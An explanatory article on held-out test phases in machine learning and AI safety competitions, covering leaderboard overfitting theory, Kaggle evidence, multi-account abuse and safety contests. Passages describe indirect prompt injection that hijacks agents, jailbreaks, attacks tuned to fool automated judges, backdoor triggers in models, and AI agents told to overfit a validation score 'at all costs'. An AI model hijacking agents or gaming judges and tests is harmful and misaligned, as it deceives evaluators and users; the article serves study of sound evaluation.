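# Held-out test phases in AI safety competitions

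## How competitions keep part of the test hidden

In a machine learning competition, an organiser sets a prediction task, teams submit answers or programs, and a fixed rule scores each entry. Kaggle, which dates from 2010, is the most widely used platform for these competitions. Organisers usually keep part of the test hidden until entries close and base the final ranking on it, so that nobody can win by tuning an entry to the test. The hidden test phase is the part of a competition that uses this material, which entrants could not see or get feedback on beforehand. The practice has since spread to AI safety competitions, in which people attack AI models, defend them or search them for planted flaws.

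### One ordinary contest

*Fake or Real* (Kaczmarek, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of the standard form, which the European Space Agency ran on Kaggle from 23 June to 23 September 2025. Entrants received pairs of short texts, each pair summarising one astronomy article. A working language model wrote one text in each pair, and a maliciously altered model wrote the other. Entrants had to pick out the genuine one.

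The organisers published the correct answers for the training pairs but only the texts for the test pairs. A team uploaded a file with a 1 or a 2 for every test pair, and its score was the share it got right. Kaggle's server calculated two scores for each submission. The public score used 45% of the test pairs, the public split, and appeared immediately on a leaderboard that every team could see. The private score used the remaining 55%, the private split, and only the organisers saw it while the contest ran. Teams did not know which pairs were in which split, so they had to try to answer every pair correctly. Each team could submit three times a day. It then chose at most two of its submissions, and their private scores decided the final ranking.

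Suppose a team writes fifty variants of a rule that counts odd-looking words and keeps the one with the best public score. Part of that variant's lead is real, and part is luck with those particular pairs that will not carry over to new ones. Adaptive overfitting is the gap between test score and true performance that arises when people choose entries based on earlier scores on the same test. *MLE-bench* (2024), which sets old Kaggle contests as tasks for AI agents, measures agents against the private leaderboards because Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones.

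*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, defines $L_S(f)$ as the average error of an entry $f$ on the test set $S$, and $L_D(f)$ as its expected error on fresh data from the same source $D$. If nobody used $S$ to choose $f$, the gap $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$ stays close to zero on a reasonably large test set. The gap can grow once people pick $f$ for its low $L_S(f)$. Organisers cannot compute $L_D(f)$ exactly, so error on the private split is used in its place, and private error minus public error estimates the gap. This estimate is good only if items were assigned to the splits at random and both splits are large enough to keep the noise down.

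The submission limit slows down entrants who try to work out the answers from their scores. An entrant who changes one answer and watches the public score learns whether the change was right, and repeating this enough times would reveal every answer in the public split. A limit of three submissions a day still allows a team about 275 over three months. A sample rule in *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) allows five a day but no more than 100 in the whole contest.

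Caps of this kind limit each team's submissions but not the total. *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (Tenorio, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30,000 submissions from 936 teams in a three-month contest to find faint signals in detector noise. Competitors may also evade the cap by registering several accounts. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organisers of a series of computer-vision contests saw some evidence of this, but could not prove it and took no action.

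Without the limit of two final picks, a team could have all 275 of its entries scored on the private split and keep the highest score, which would again partly reflect the luck of having many tries.

Competitions differ in how much of the test they hide. In the gravitational-wave contest, the private score covered all 8,000 test samples, including the small fraction used for the public scores, so the final ranking was partly based on samples that had already been scored. Stricter contests withhold the test items themselves, because teams can study them even without labels. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes Kaggle contests that give teams a few examples and load the real test set only when a team submits.

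### Three kinds of safety contest

Many AI safety contests use a live model that reacts to what participants do, unlike a text pair or a stretch of detector noise. What the organiser needs to hide depends on whether participants submit attacks on the model, defences for it, or detectors of hidden flaws.

Attack contests are a form of red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system with permission to find how it fails. In a large early example, thousands of attendees at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference probed language models that leading companies had supplied. Mislove, then an official in the White House science office, said the goal was to better understand the models' risks, and the organisers planned to give the data to the companies so that they could improve their models. An event with that aim hardly needs a hidden phase, because a new failure is worth knowing about however many tries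 it took to find it.

In scored contests, entrants work through scenarios, which are test situations with a set harmful goal and a set rule for what counts as success. Some scenarios call for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Others call for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this attack agent hijacking. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*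 (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts, or about 3.2%, in a contest on the platform of the security company Gray Swan.

An attacker can tune an attack to the one available model and end up with an attack that works on no other model. An attacker can also tune to the judge, so if a program does the scoring, some entries may earn points even though the model did nothing harmful.

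In a defence contest, entrants submit a protection, such as a filter, a set of standing instructions or a repaired model. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, list one from 2023 in which 44 teams developed ways to repair sabotaged image classifiers. With language models, an organiser can instead plant a secret in the model's instructions and let attackers try to extract it. A defender who knows the practice attacks can raise their score by blocking only those, without improving protection against new ones. Defenders can also win by crippling the model, since a model that refuses everything leaks nothing, so the scoring has to cover ordinary usefulness too.

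In detector contests, entrants develop methods for finding a flaw planted in a model. The flaw is usually a trojan, or backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Kotowski and colleagues ran a detector contest on Kaggle in 2025, using 45 models that forecast spacecraft data. The 217 teams received all the models and had to reconstruct each one's trigger. Results on 15 models determined the public leaderboard, and results on the other 30 determined the private one. One model in the private split had no trigger, to check for false alarms. Teams could submit three times a day and choose two final entries.

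The winner of that contest assumed that humans had designed the triggers and had therefore kept them simple, and estimated their size from an example in the contest documents. These assumptions were sensible, and relying on them could not lower the winner's score on the private split, because the same people had designed its triggers in the same way. The organisers had partly foreseen this problem and included one randomly generated trigger that nobody could have guessed. The winner reconstructed that one well too, so the method did more than exploit the organisers' habits. The contest does not show how well the method would work against a different saboteur, because, as Kotowski and colleagues themselves point out, the contest covered a single attack scenario with a fixed trigger size.

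TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, kept whole models hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on its own machines, with no network connection, against models the teams never saw. For an image-classification round in February 2021, NIST released 1,007 models for training, used another 288 for the official scores and kept 288 more in reserve. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compared results on all three sets in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Detectors often overfitted to the training models, doing better on them than on the other two sets. They did not do significantly better on the scored models than on the reserve, so repeated scoring had not visibly made the test less reliable in the submission histories the researchers examined.

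Model developers can overfit to a competition without entering it. Organisers often pass attacks to them or publish some afterwards, and a developer can train the next model on these. That model will do well against those attacks whether or not it resists new ones. After their contest, He and Zharmagambetov released only 95 of the successful attacks, none of which had worked when tried on a closed model.

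| Who | What they can overfit to | How the result misleads | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The one target model | The attack looks general and works on that model alone | A model they have not met |
| Attackers | The judge | Points go to replies that did no harm | A second judge, or people who recheck the successes |
| Defenders | Attacks known from the practice phase | The defence looks strong and fails against new attacks | Unseen attacks, or attackers who can respond to the defence |
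| Detector builders | The released models and the organiser's habits in planting flaws | The detector misses flaws of another make | Models that somebody else sabotaged in another way |
| Model developers | Attacks that became public after a contest | The next model resists the old list only | New attacks |

An organiser can therefore hold back quite different things:

- Test items: the 55% of text pairs behind the private score in the European Space Agency's contest.
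- Secrets: a fresh password in the model's instructions for the final phase.
- Scenarios: an agent that pays invoices, after practice on one that books travel.
- Whole models: the 288 reserve models in the TrojAI round.
- Defences: a filter that attackers meet for the first time in the last phase.
- Attacks: a stock of working attacks that stays unpublished until every defence is in.

### Ranking the entrants and measuring the model

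In the text-pair contest, the private score both ranked the entries and estimated how well each would do on new texts, because the entries themselves were being tested. Attack contests separate these two purposes, since the organiser ranks the attackers while companies and regulators mostly want to know about the model under attack.

A reliable ranking requires only that all entrants be tested on the same hidden material and that the gaps between their scores be larger than the noise. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many entrants have nearly equal scores, small random differences between the two splits can change their order, even without overfitting. In the spacecraft contest, the top five places were statistically secure, but the order from sixth to twelfth was not.

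Measuring the model's robustness also requires knowing what the attackers did. Suppose two teams attack a model in ten hidden scenarios, making 400 attempts between them. Team A breaks the model in six scenarios and team B in four, so A wins. If three of those scenarios are the same for both teams, the model failed in 2.5% of attempts (10 of 400), in 50% of the pairings of a team with a scenario (10 of 20), and in 70% of the scenarios (7 of 10). The ranking is the same in each case, so it gives no reason to choose one rate over another. The rates are also harder to interpret because teams that earn points for breaks will spend their time where the model is easiest to break.

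When a model enters a competition can also matter. OpenAI's o3 joined another Gray Swan contest late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because attackers had already practised on other models. The late entry need not affect the ranking of attackers if they all got access to o3 at the same time, but it does matter for comparing o3 with other models. A hidden phase that identifies the best attacker yields a usable figure for the model only if the organiser has also controlled how many attempts each model received, who made them, and how much practice those attackers had.

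Researchers disagree about which precautions make a contest result trustworthy. Some hold that the final test must stay sealed because every reported score reveals a little about it. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) discusses this case alongside a proof that developers can overfit to a test set they never see. Others hold that reusing a test does little harm in practice, and can point to the 120 Kaggle contests in which Roelofs and colleagues found little to no sign of adaptive overfitting. A third view is that only attackers who adapt to the model they are attacking can show how secure it is, since real adversaries, as CAISI stresses, keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences.

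## The case for a sealed final test

One reason to seal the final test is to limit how far luck can move a score. If a team chooses its entry before seeing any scores on the hidden items, there is a firm limit on how far the entry's score is likely to be from its true performance. If the team has used earlier scores on the same items to make that choice, the limit no longer holds, and the error can be several times larger.

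### Entries chosen in advance

Suppose an organiser has $n$ test items, drawn independently from one source, and an entry $f$ that nobody chose with the help of those items. Its error on the test, $L_S(f)$, is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that this average misses the true error $L_D(f)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $k$ such entries, the chance that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, put the two together:

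$$\Pr\{\text{some entry has } |L_S(f)-L_D(f)|>\varepsilon\}\;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. On 4,000 items, the margin at 95% confidence is 2.1 percentage points for a single entry, 3.5 points for 400 entries and 4.7 points for a million. The margin grows only slowly with the number of entries because that number is inside a logarithm.

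A private split meets the condition because teams choose their final entries before they see any private score. The private items therefore do not influence the choice, however many public scores the teams have seen. If 1,000 teams pick two entries each and the private split has 4,000 items, all 2,000 private scores will lie within 3.8 points of their true values, again at 95% confidence. The organiser does not have to trust the teams, count their accounts or know their methods.

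Public scores have no such protection, because a team can choose each new entry based on its earlier scores. One could try to extend the bound to every entry the team might have submitted. A score on 4,000 yes/no items can take 4,001 values, so there are $4001^{400}$ possible sequences of 400 scores, and each might lead the team to a different next entry. A union bound over all of these entries has a margin of 64 points, which sets no limit because guessing already gets half the answers right.

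### Four hundred random guesses

A simple trick shows that losing a guarantee can cause problems, though it need not. Blum and Hardt describe one version of the trick, and Zheng (2015) gives a slightly stronger one in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*.

Suppose a contest has 4,000 public items with yes/no answers, and a team that knows nothing about the subject submits 400 lists of random answers. About half of the lists score below 50% on the public items. The team reverses every answer in those lists, so all 400 now score at least 50%. For each item in its final entry, the team gives the answer that most of the 400 lists give.

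A random list's score on 4,000 items has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points and is on average 0.63 points away from 50%. After the team reverses the lists that score below 50%, the lists are right on an average of about 50.63% of the public items. On any one of those items, an average of 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The private items have no influence on which lists the team reverses, so the votes on them split evenly on average and the final entry scores about 50%.

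| Random submissions | Margin if all entries were fixed in advance | Expected public accuracy of the vote | Expected private accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 3.7 points | 69% | 50% |
| 6,400 | 3.9 points | 84% | 50% |

The 400 random lists stay within the bound, since the team wrote them without looking at any score. Only the last entry exceeds it, with a public score 10 points above its true score. For $k$ submissions and $n$ public test items, the public gain is roughly $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$ while small, so four times as many submissions double it. The 275 submissions that one team could make in the European Space Agency's contest would be enough to reach 58% on a public split of this size.

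Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would lower the figure for 400 submissions to about 57%. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 items, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within a thousand submissions. Rounding the published scores does little to stop this. Blum and Hardt prove that the trick works as long as scores are accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 points here, and Kaggle at the time rounded to five decimal places.

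No serious team submits random answers, but many teams combine their best-scoring models into one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that the voting attack's result is close to what such ordinary methods produce. They also find that the danger shrinks when each item has many possible answers, because with $m$ possible answers an attacker needs at least about $m$ times as many submissions for the same false gain. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 categories, their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores, even with a good model to start from. Safety contests get less of this protection because their outcomes are usually yes or no, such as whether the model broke its rules or whether the detector was right.

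These are worst cases, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting of any kind in the Kaggle contests they examined. A sealed test is still useful because its score is sound whether or not entrants behave like typical Kaggle teams, and an organiser seldom knows in advance whether they will.

### Leaderboards that release less

An organiser might hope to do without the seal by making the public scores less informative. Blum and Hardt's proposal, the Ladder, works like this:

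1. The organiser picks a step size $\eta$, say one percentage point.
2. When a team submits an entry, the server calculates its error on the public items.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best released error by more than $\eta$, the server releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. This becomes the team's new best.
4. Otherwise the server shows the old best again, and the team learns only that the new entry was not clearly better.

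In the random-guess example, almost all of the 400 lists would bring no new score, so the team would not know which ones to reverse. The proof again relies on counting possible histories. Error lies between 0 and 1 and each release lowers it by at least about one step, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ releases, however many entries the team submits. A history needs to record only which submissions produced a release and at what value, because that is all the team has learned. There are far fewer such histories than sequences of 400 full scores, so the union bound becomes useful again.

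The Ladder does not give an accurate score for every entry. Its guarantee covers what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time in the contest between the displayed best score and the true error of the best entry so far. Two things contribute to this gap: the rounding, of size $\eta$, and the statistical error $\varepsilon$. A smaller step reduces the rounding but allows more releases, which raises $\varepsilon$. The two balance when $\eta^3$ is about $\log(kn)/n$, and this gives the bound:

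$$\text{leaderboard error} \;=\; O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples. The Ladder's error grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so a team can submit almost without limit. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for entries fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap between the Ladder's error and this limit by adding random noise to the comparisons and the released scores, which reduces the error to about $n^{-0.4}$. He shows that no leaderboard whose released scores stay close to the measured ones, including the original Ladder, can do better than $n^{-1/3}$.

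The Ladder did well in Blum and Hardt's tests. They ran the voting attack, adapted to work better against the Ladder, on a simulated contest with 4,000 public labels. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance, while the ordinary leaderboard's became badly inflated. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, with only a few changes in the top ten. Both tests used a variant that sets its own step size, and Zheng later found an attack that defeats this variant.

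*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar rule on a leaderboard where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems. An agent takes first place only if it beats the best score by a margin set for each problem. These problems have no hidden sample to overfit, so the margin is meant to keep trivial changes and rounding differences from changing the top rankings.

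The Ladder needs a large number of test items. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of that number, so halving the error takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for entries fixed in advance. Zheng estimates that an error of one percentage point requires about a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms, and says most competitions could not supply that many. A sealed test can score 2,000 final entries to the same precision with about 56,000 items. Zheng's figure comes from an upper bound, so the Ladder may do better in practice, but an organiser who wants a guarantee needs far fewer hidden items if the test is scored only once.

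*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents another way to limit feedback, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study a training set freely but can reach the hidden set only through the algorithm. For each question, such as how accurate a certain model is, the algorithm calculates the answer on both sets and compares the two, adding random noise to the comparison. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted to the training data, and the algorithm returns the hidden-set answer with noise added. Each such correction uses one unit of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

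The noise limits how much any single hidden item can affect what the analyst sees. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. The noise allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 hidden examples, each with a random label and 10,000 attributes unrelated to it. Their simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training and the hidden data, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored above 63% on the same hidden data, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could use the hidden data only through Thresholdout, the overfitting to that data almost disappeared, but the answers could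 be off by up to four points. The proof does not cover the settings used in this experiment.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and release only a pass or fail for each hypothesis. The analyst can then test exponentially many false hypotheses, as long as the search stops after a few true ones. This might be enough to certify that a defence meets a set standard. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another hidden set solely for calculating any figure published for a hypothesis that has passed, so even here the final number comes from sealed data.

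### One team, thirty accounts

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, and so its guarantee depends on knowing who the teams are. Zheng extends the bound to a participant with $M$ accounts, and the error becomes

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{M\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

The number of accounts stays outside the logarithm, so eight accounts double the bound, and keeping the error the same would take eight times as many items. A participant who opens a new account for every submission removes the protection, because the first score on any account is always new and the server always releases it. Showing only exact ranks does not help either. Zheng describes how someone with two accounts could use the ranks alone to work up to a perfect score.

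Blum and Hardt suggest a version that does not depend on the identity of the teams. It keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, and compares every new entry with these records from the top down. Blum and Hardt call this version more conservative.

The best-known case of a team using multiple accounts came from ImageNet's annual challenge, whose server allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft.

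The organisers described two advantages. The team could use test scores to choose the best of many nearly identical systems, which the organisers thought would bring "a small but potentially significant advantage". It could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. Baidu and Google were only 0.22 points apart, so a small advantage could have determined which ranked higher, though nobody has shown that it did. The organisers declared the team's results not directly comparable with those of other teams. They asked Baidu not to submit entries for 12 months, partly because later entries might build on what the team had already learned, including entries to other tasks that used some of the same data. The team apologised for what it called a mistake.

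The Ladder's error bound would have been about three times as large with 30 accounts as with one. If the final ranking had used images that the server had never scored, the extra submissions would have given no advantage. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) gives the general rule that organisers should evaluate contestants only on examples for which the server never reported any accuracy. The gravitational-wave contest did not meet this standard because its private score included the items used for the public score.

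### Fresh draws for every submission

An organiser with a large hidden pool can instead score each submission on a new sample. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, does this during development. Its entrants write programs that predict whether a given AI system will answer a given test question correctly. Each submission gets feedback on a newly drawn part of the hidden data, with at most 1,000 pairings of an AI system and a question, according to Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. The organisers hid whole benchmarks by randomly assigning each one to a training pool or a test pool. The final score, which counts alongside a manual review of each team's code and report, uses the same hidden sample for all teams. Teams could submit code until 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS's *The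 Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

Drawing new test items for each submission removes most of the advantage a team can get from lucky scores. In a yes/no contest that scores every submission on the same 1,000 items, the voting trick with 400 random submissions would reach about 69% accuracy. If the server instead drew 1,000 items each time from a pool of 10,000, the vote would be right on about 52% of the pool. With a pool of 100,000, the gain over chance would be 0.2 points. The gain is inversely proportional to the size of the pool, because most of what a team learns from one draw concerns items that the next draw leaves out.

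The draws also add noise. Two samples of 1,000 yes/no items will differ by a couple of points by chance, so a team cannot tell whether its second program is better or had easier questions. This is a good reason to rank everyone on a common sample at the end. Stanford's rules do not reserve unused items for that sample, so some of them may already have been used for feedback. The effect of this reuse depends on the size of the pool.

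Fresh draws also don't stop a team from tuning to the pool as a whole. Stanford's feedback lists results separately for each AI system and benchmark, under anonymous labels that stay the same across submissions. After thirty submissions, a team has up to thirty results on each hidden benchmark and can keep whatever methods happen to score well on them. If the pool had 20 benchmarks, testing on new benchmarks would reveal this problem, but testing on new questions from the same 20 would not. The rules forbid teams from identifying the benchmarks behind the labels for use in development, but a team can tune to a benchmark without knowing its name. Stanford AIMS gives a more practical reason for redrawing, that it covers the whole pool with feedback while limiting the work of scoring each submission.

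### How well the theory fits safety contests

Detector contests suit a sealed final test best, because an organiser can build sabotaged models by a random recipe, set some aside and treat them as independent items. However, the number of hidden models is small. The 288 in the TrojAI round give a margin of error of 8 points on the accuracy of a single detector fixed in advance. TrojAI's comparison of scored and reserve models showed no visible leak, but it is also hard to interpret. Reese and colleagues note that a team's submissions sometimes came from several sub-teams that performed at different levels, and that teams that had met the target for a round tended to switch to experimental methods that scored worse.

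Defence contests fit less well, because nobody draws attacks independently from a fixed source. Attackers copy each other and reuse what works. A sealed stock of 1,000 attacks might consist of ten ideas with 100 variants each. If outcomes for variants of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, the stock is worth about 20 independent attacks for estimating a success rate. An organiser who put $n = 1{,}000$ into Hoeffding's formula would report a margin of 4 points, which is far too narrow. Scenarios are scarcer than attacks, and even 40 independent ones would give a margin of 21 points for one defence.

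Part of the theory holds even when test items are not independent. Dwork and colleagues prove that if $b$ bits are enough to describe all the feedback a team has received, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most $2^b$, whatever the distribution of the data. Ten pass-or-fail answers could turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about one in a thousand. A sealed test gives no feedback, so $b$ is zero and the risk does not rise. The case for secrecy therefore also holds for clustered attacks. With clustered attacks, however, the organiser cannot use the simple formula for the original risk, so cannot justify a margin based on the raw number of attacks.

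In contests where people attack a live model, the organiser has little control over the feedback. The Ladder and Thresholdout work by withholding scores, but an attacker reads the model's reply and can usually tell how close the attempt came. Hiding the judge's verdict would remove only part of this feedback. For such contests, sealing the final test means using scenarios or models that the attackers have not practised on, and the protection lasts only until the first reply. To get a score that the theorems strictly cover, an organiser would have to collect finished attacks from each team and run them once.

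The theorems also assume that the source of the test items doesn't depend on what the entrant submits. If a filter stops 98% of a sealed set of attacks, that figure is a fair estimate of how often it stops attacks of that kind. Attackers who have studied the filter will write different attacks, and none of these bounds applies to how often those will succeed.

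## The case that repeated testing does little harm

The bounds in the previous section allow for a team that sets out to exploit its scores, but most teams are just trying to build a better model. Researchers including Rebecca Roelofs, Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt argue that, under these conditions, people can reuse a test for years with little harm. Their largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle.

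### What 120 Kaggle contests showed

Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and a scoring rule used by at least ten of the contests. They focused on the 34 that scored entries by plain accuracy, because for these they could calculate how large a gap between public and private scores chance alone would produce. They measured the gap as public minus private accuracy.

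Plots of every submission's public accuracy against its private accuracy show the two rising together and staying nearly equal in 33 of the 34 contests. One of these contests had more than 35,000 submissions. If teams had mainly been fitting the public items, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stalled.

They then repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four contests with the most submissions, two showed little sign of overfitting. In the third, public scores were about one percentage point higher than private ones, and in the fourth they were lower by a similar amount.

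The last test was the strictest. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues kept the total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random division of the items would give a gap at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps appeared more often than chance would explain. They were most common in the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from adaptive overfitting. With 100,000 items, though, even a trivial gap counts as significant, and many entries resemble each other, so their gaps are not independent. One of the paper's peer reviewers suggested the more precise conclusion that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists and that its extent is mild, and this seems the fairest reading.

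Averaged over all submissions, the gap in most of the accuracy contests fell within two points of zero, about as often below as above. Five contests had larger positive gaps, and each had something wrong with its test:

- In a contest on recognising floor surfaces from robot sensors, the organisers had not split the items at random.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
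- One contest had a public set of 90 items.
- Two had private sets of 209 and 100 items.

Small test sets can produce large gaps between public and held-out scores without any overfitting. An entry with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about four points too high or too low on 90 items. All teams face the same 90 items, so if these are unusually easy, every public score is too high, and averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove the error. Small sets are also easier to exploit. With 275 submissions, the random-vote trick would reach about 92% on 90 public items, compared with 58% on 4,000.

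Roelofs and colleagues do not count the five outliers as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and they question whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable at all. Another reviewer objected to setting the outliers aside. That reviewer thought it sensible to divide the brain recordings by person, since a method has to work on new people, and had found adaptive overfitting especially troublesome in such nearly random data.

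The Kaggle study also cannot show how entrants would have behaved without a private split, because every contest had one and entrants knew it would decide the result. Evidence from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, partly fills this gap, since researchers had reused the test images in both for almost a decade. Recht and others built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, even though the newer models had had more time to adapt to the old images.

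### Why reuse may do so little harm

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that people submit similar models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. Classifiers with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on 62%. If two classifiers succeed and fail on nearly the same images, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will also overstate the accuracy of the other, so scoring the second adds little risk of a misleading result. The ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to be scored on 50,000 images with every accuracy estimate off by less than one percentage point. Accounting for similarity makes that number about four times as large. For models chosen using earlier scores, the proof needs the stronger assumption that a fairly small set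 of models resembles everything the developer might have submitted.

Other explanations concern how developers use test results. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Mania and colleagues also mention Zrnic and Hardt, who get better guarantees by assuming that developers make little use of old results. Mania's group expects several such explanations to be true together.

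Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea that winning strategies are short. A strategy that fits into a few words cannot carry much information about the quirks of one test set. They had an AI agent develop models on eight datasets, using scores from a validation set. A second agent then summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, which had the training data but not the validation set or the first agent's code, built a model from the summary alone. Even with 32-token summaries, these models largely matched the performance of the originals. In a separate experiment, the first agent was told only whether each model beat its previous best, and it did at least as well as with full scores.

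They also made the agents overfit deliberately, by giving them the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Those false gains disappeared when another agent had to work from a short summary. This supports the explanation, but the experiment also shows that the reassuring result can easily fail when agents aim only to raise the score.

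### Contests in which people attack on purpose

Some safety contests resemble those that Roelofs and colleagues studied. The European Space Agency's contest on text pairs used the standard Kaggle format, and there is no obvious reason its entrants would overfit more than others. TrojAI's results are also consistent with little overfitting, since its detectors did about as well on the reserve models as on the scored ones.

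Attack contests differ from Kaggle, where building a better model was an easier way to climb the leaderboard than fitting the public items. An attacker gains from anything that works, including a peculiarity of one model, scenario or judge, and the whole task is to look for such peculiarities. This resembles the condition in which Bertran and colleagues found overfitting, although they changed both the instructions and the access to data, so their result does not show which mattered more. The attacks' successes may still be real, as when an agent pays a false invoice, but they may not show how well the same attackers would do on other scenarios, or whether a defence that works on these scenarios would work on others.

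The explanations also apply less well to contests that pay for new attacks. Similarity between entries protects a test, but it comes from entrants using the same standard methods, and these contests reward people for departing from them. A successful attack may depend on exact details that any short summary would leave out. An organiser could check this by giving a one-line description of an attack idea to someone who has not seen the scenario and asking them to produce a working attack from it.

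Recent contests on attacking AI agents have used about 40 scenarios, so they are closer in size to the outliers than to the healthy Kaggle contests. Hundreds of thousands of attempts do not make 40 scenarios a large sample, just as 4,000 recordings did not make seven people one. If an organiser split 40 independent scenarios into two equal halves and a team's true success rate was 50%, the difference between its two scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. A one-point effect of the kind found on Kaggle, or even a ten-point effect, could not be distinguished from chance.

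This comparison is an inference. Roelofs and colleagues did not study attack contests, and their outliers did not show adaptive overfitting either. But their reassuring results come from large, randomly divided tests, so an organiser with 40 scenarios cannot rely on them.

### Private testing on language model leaderboards

Since 2025 the argument has moved to language models, whose developers have strong commercial reasons to rank first. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the Llama 4 release.

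The highest score among several versions of a model is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

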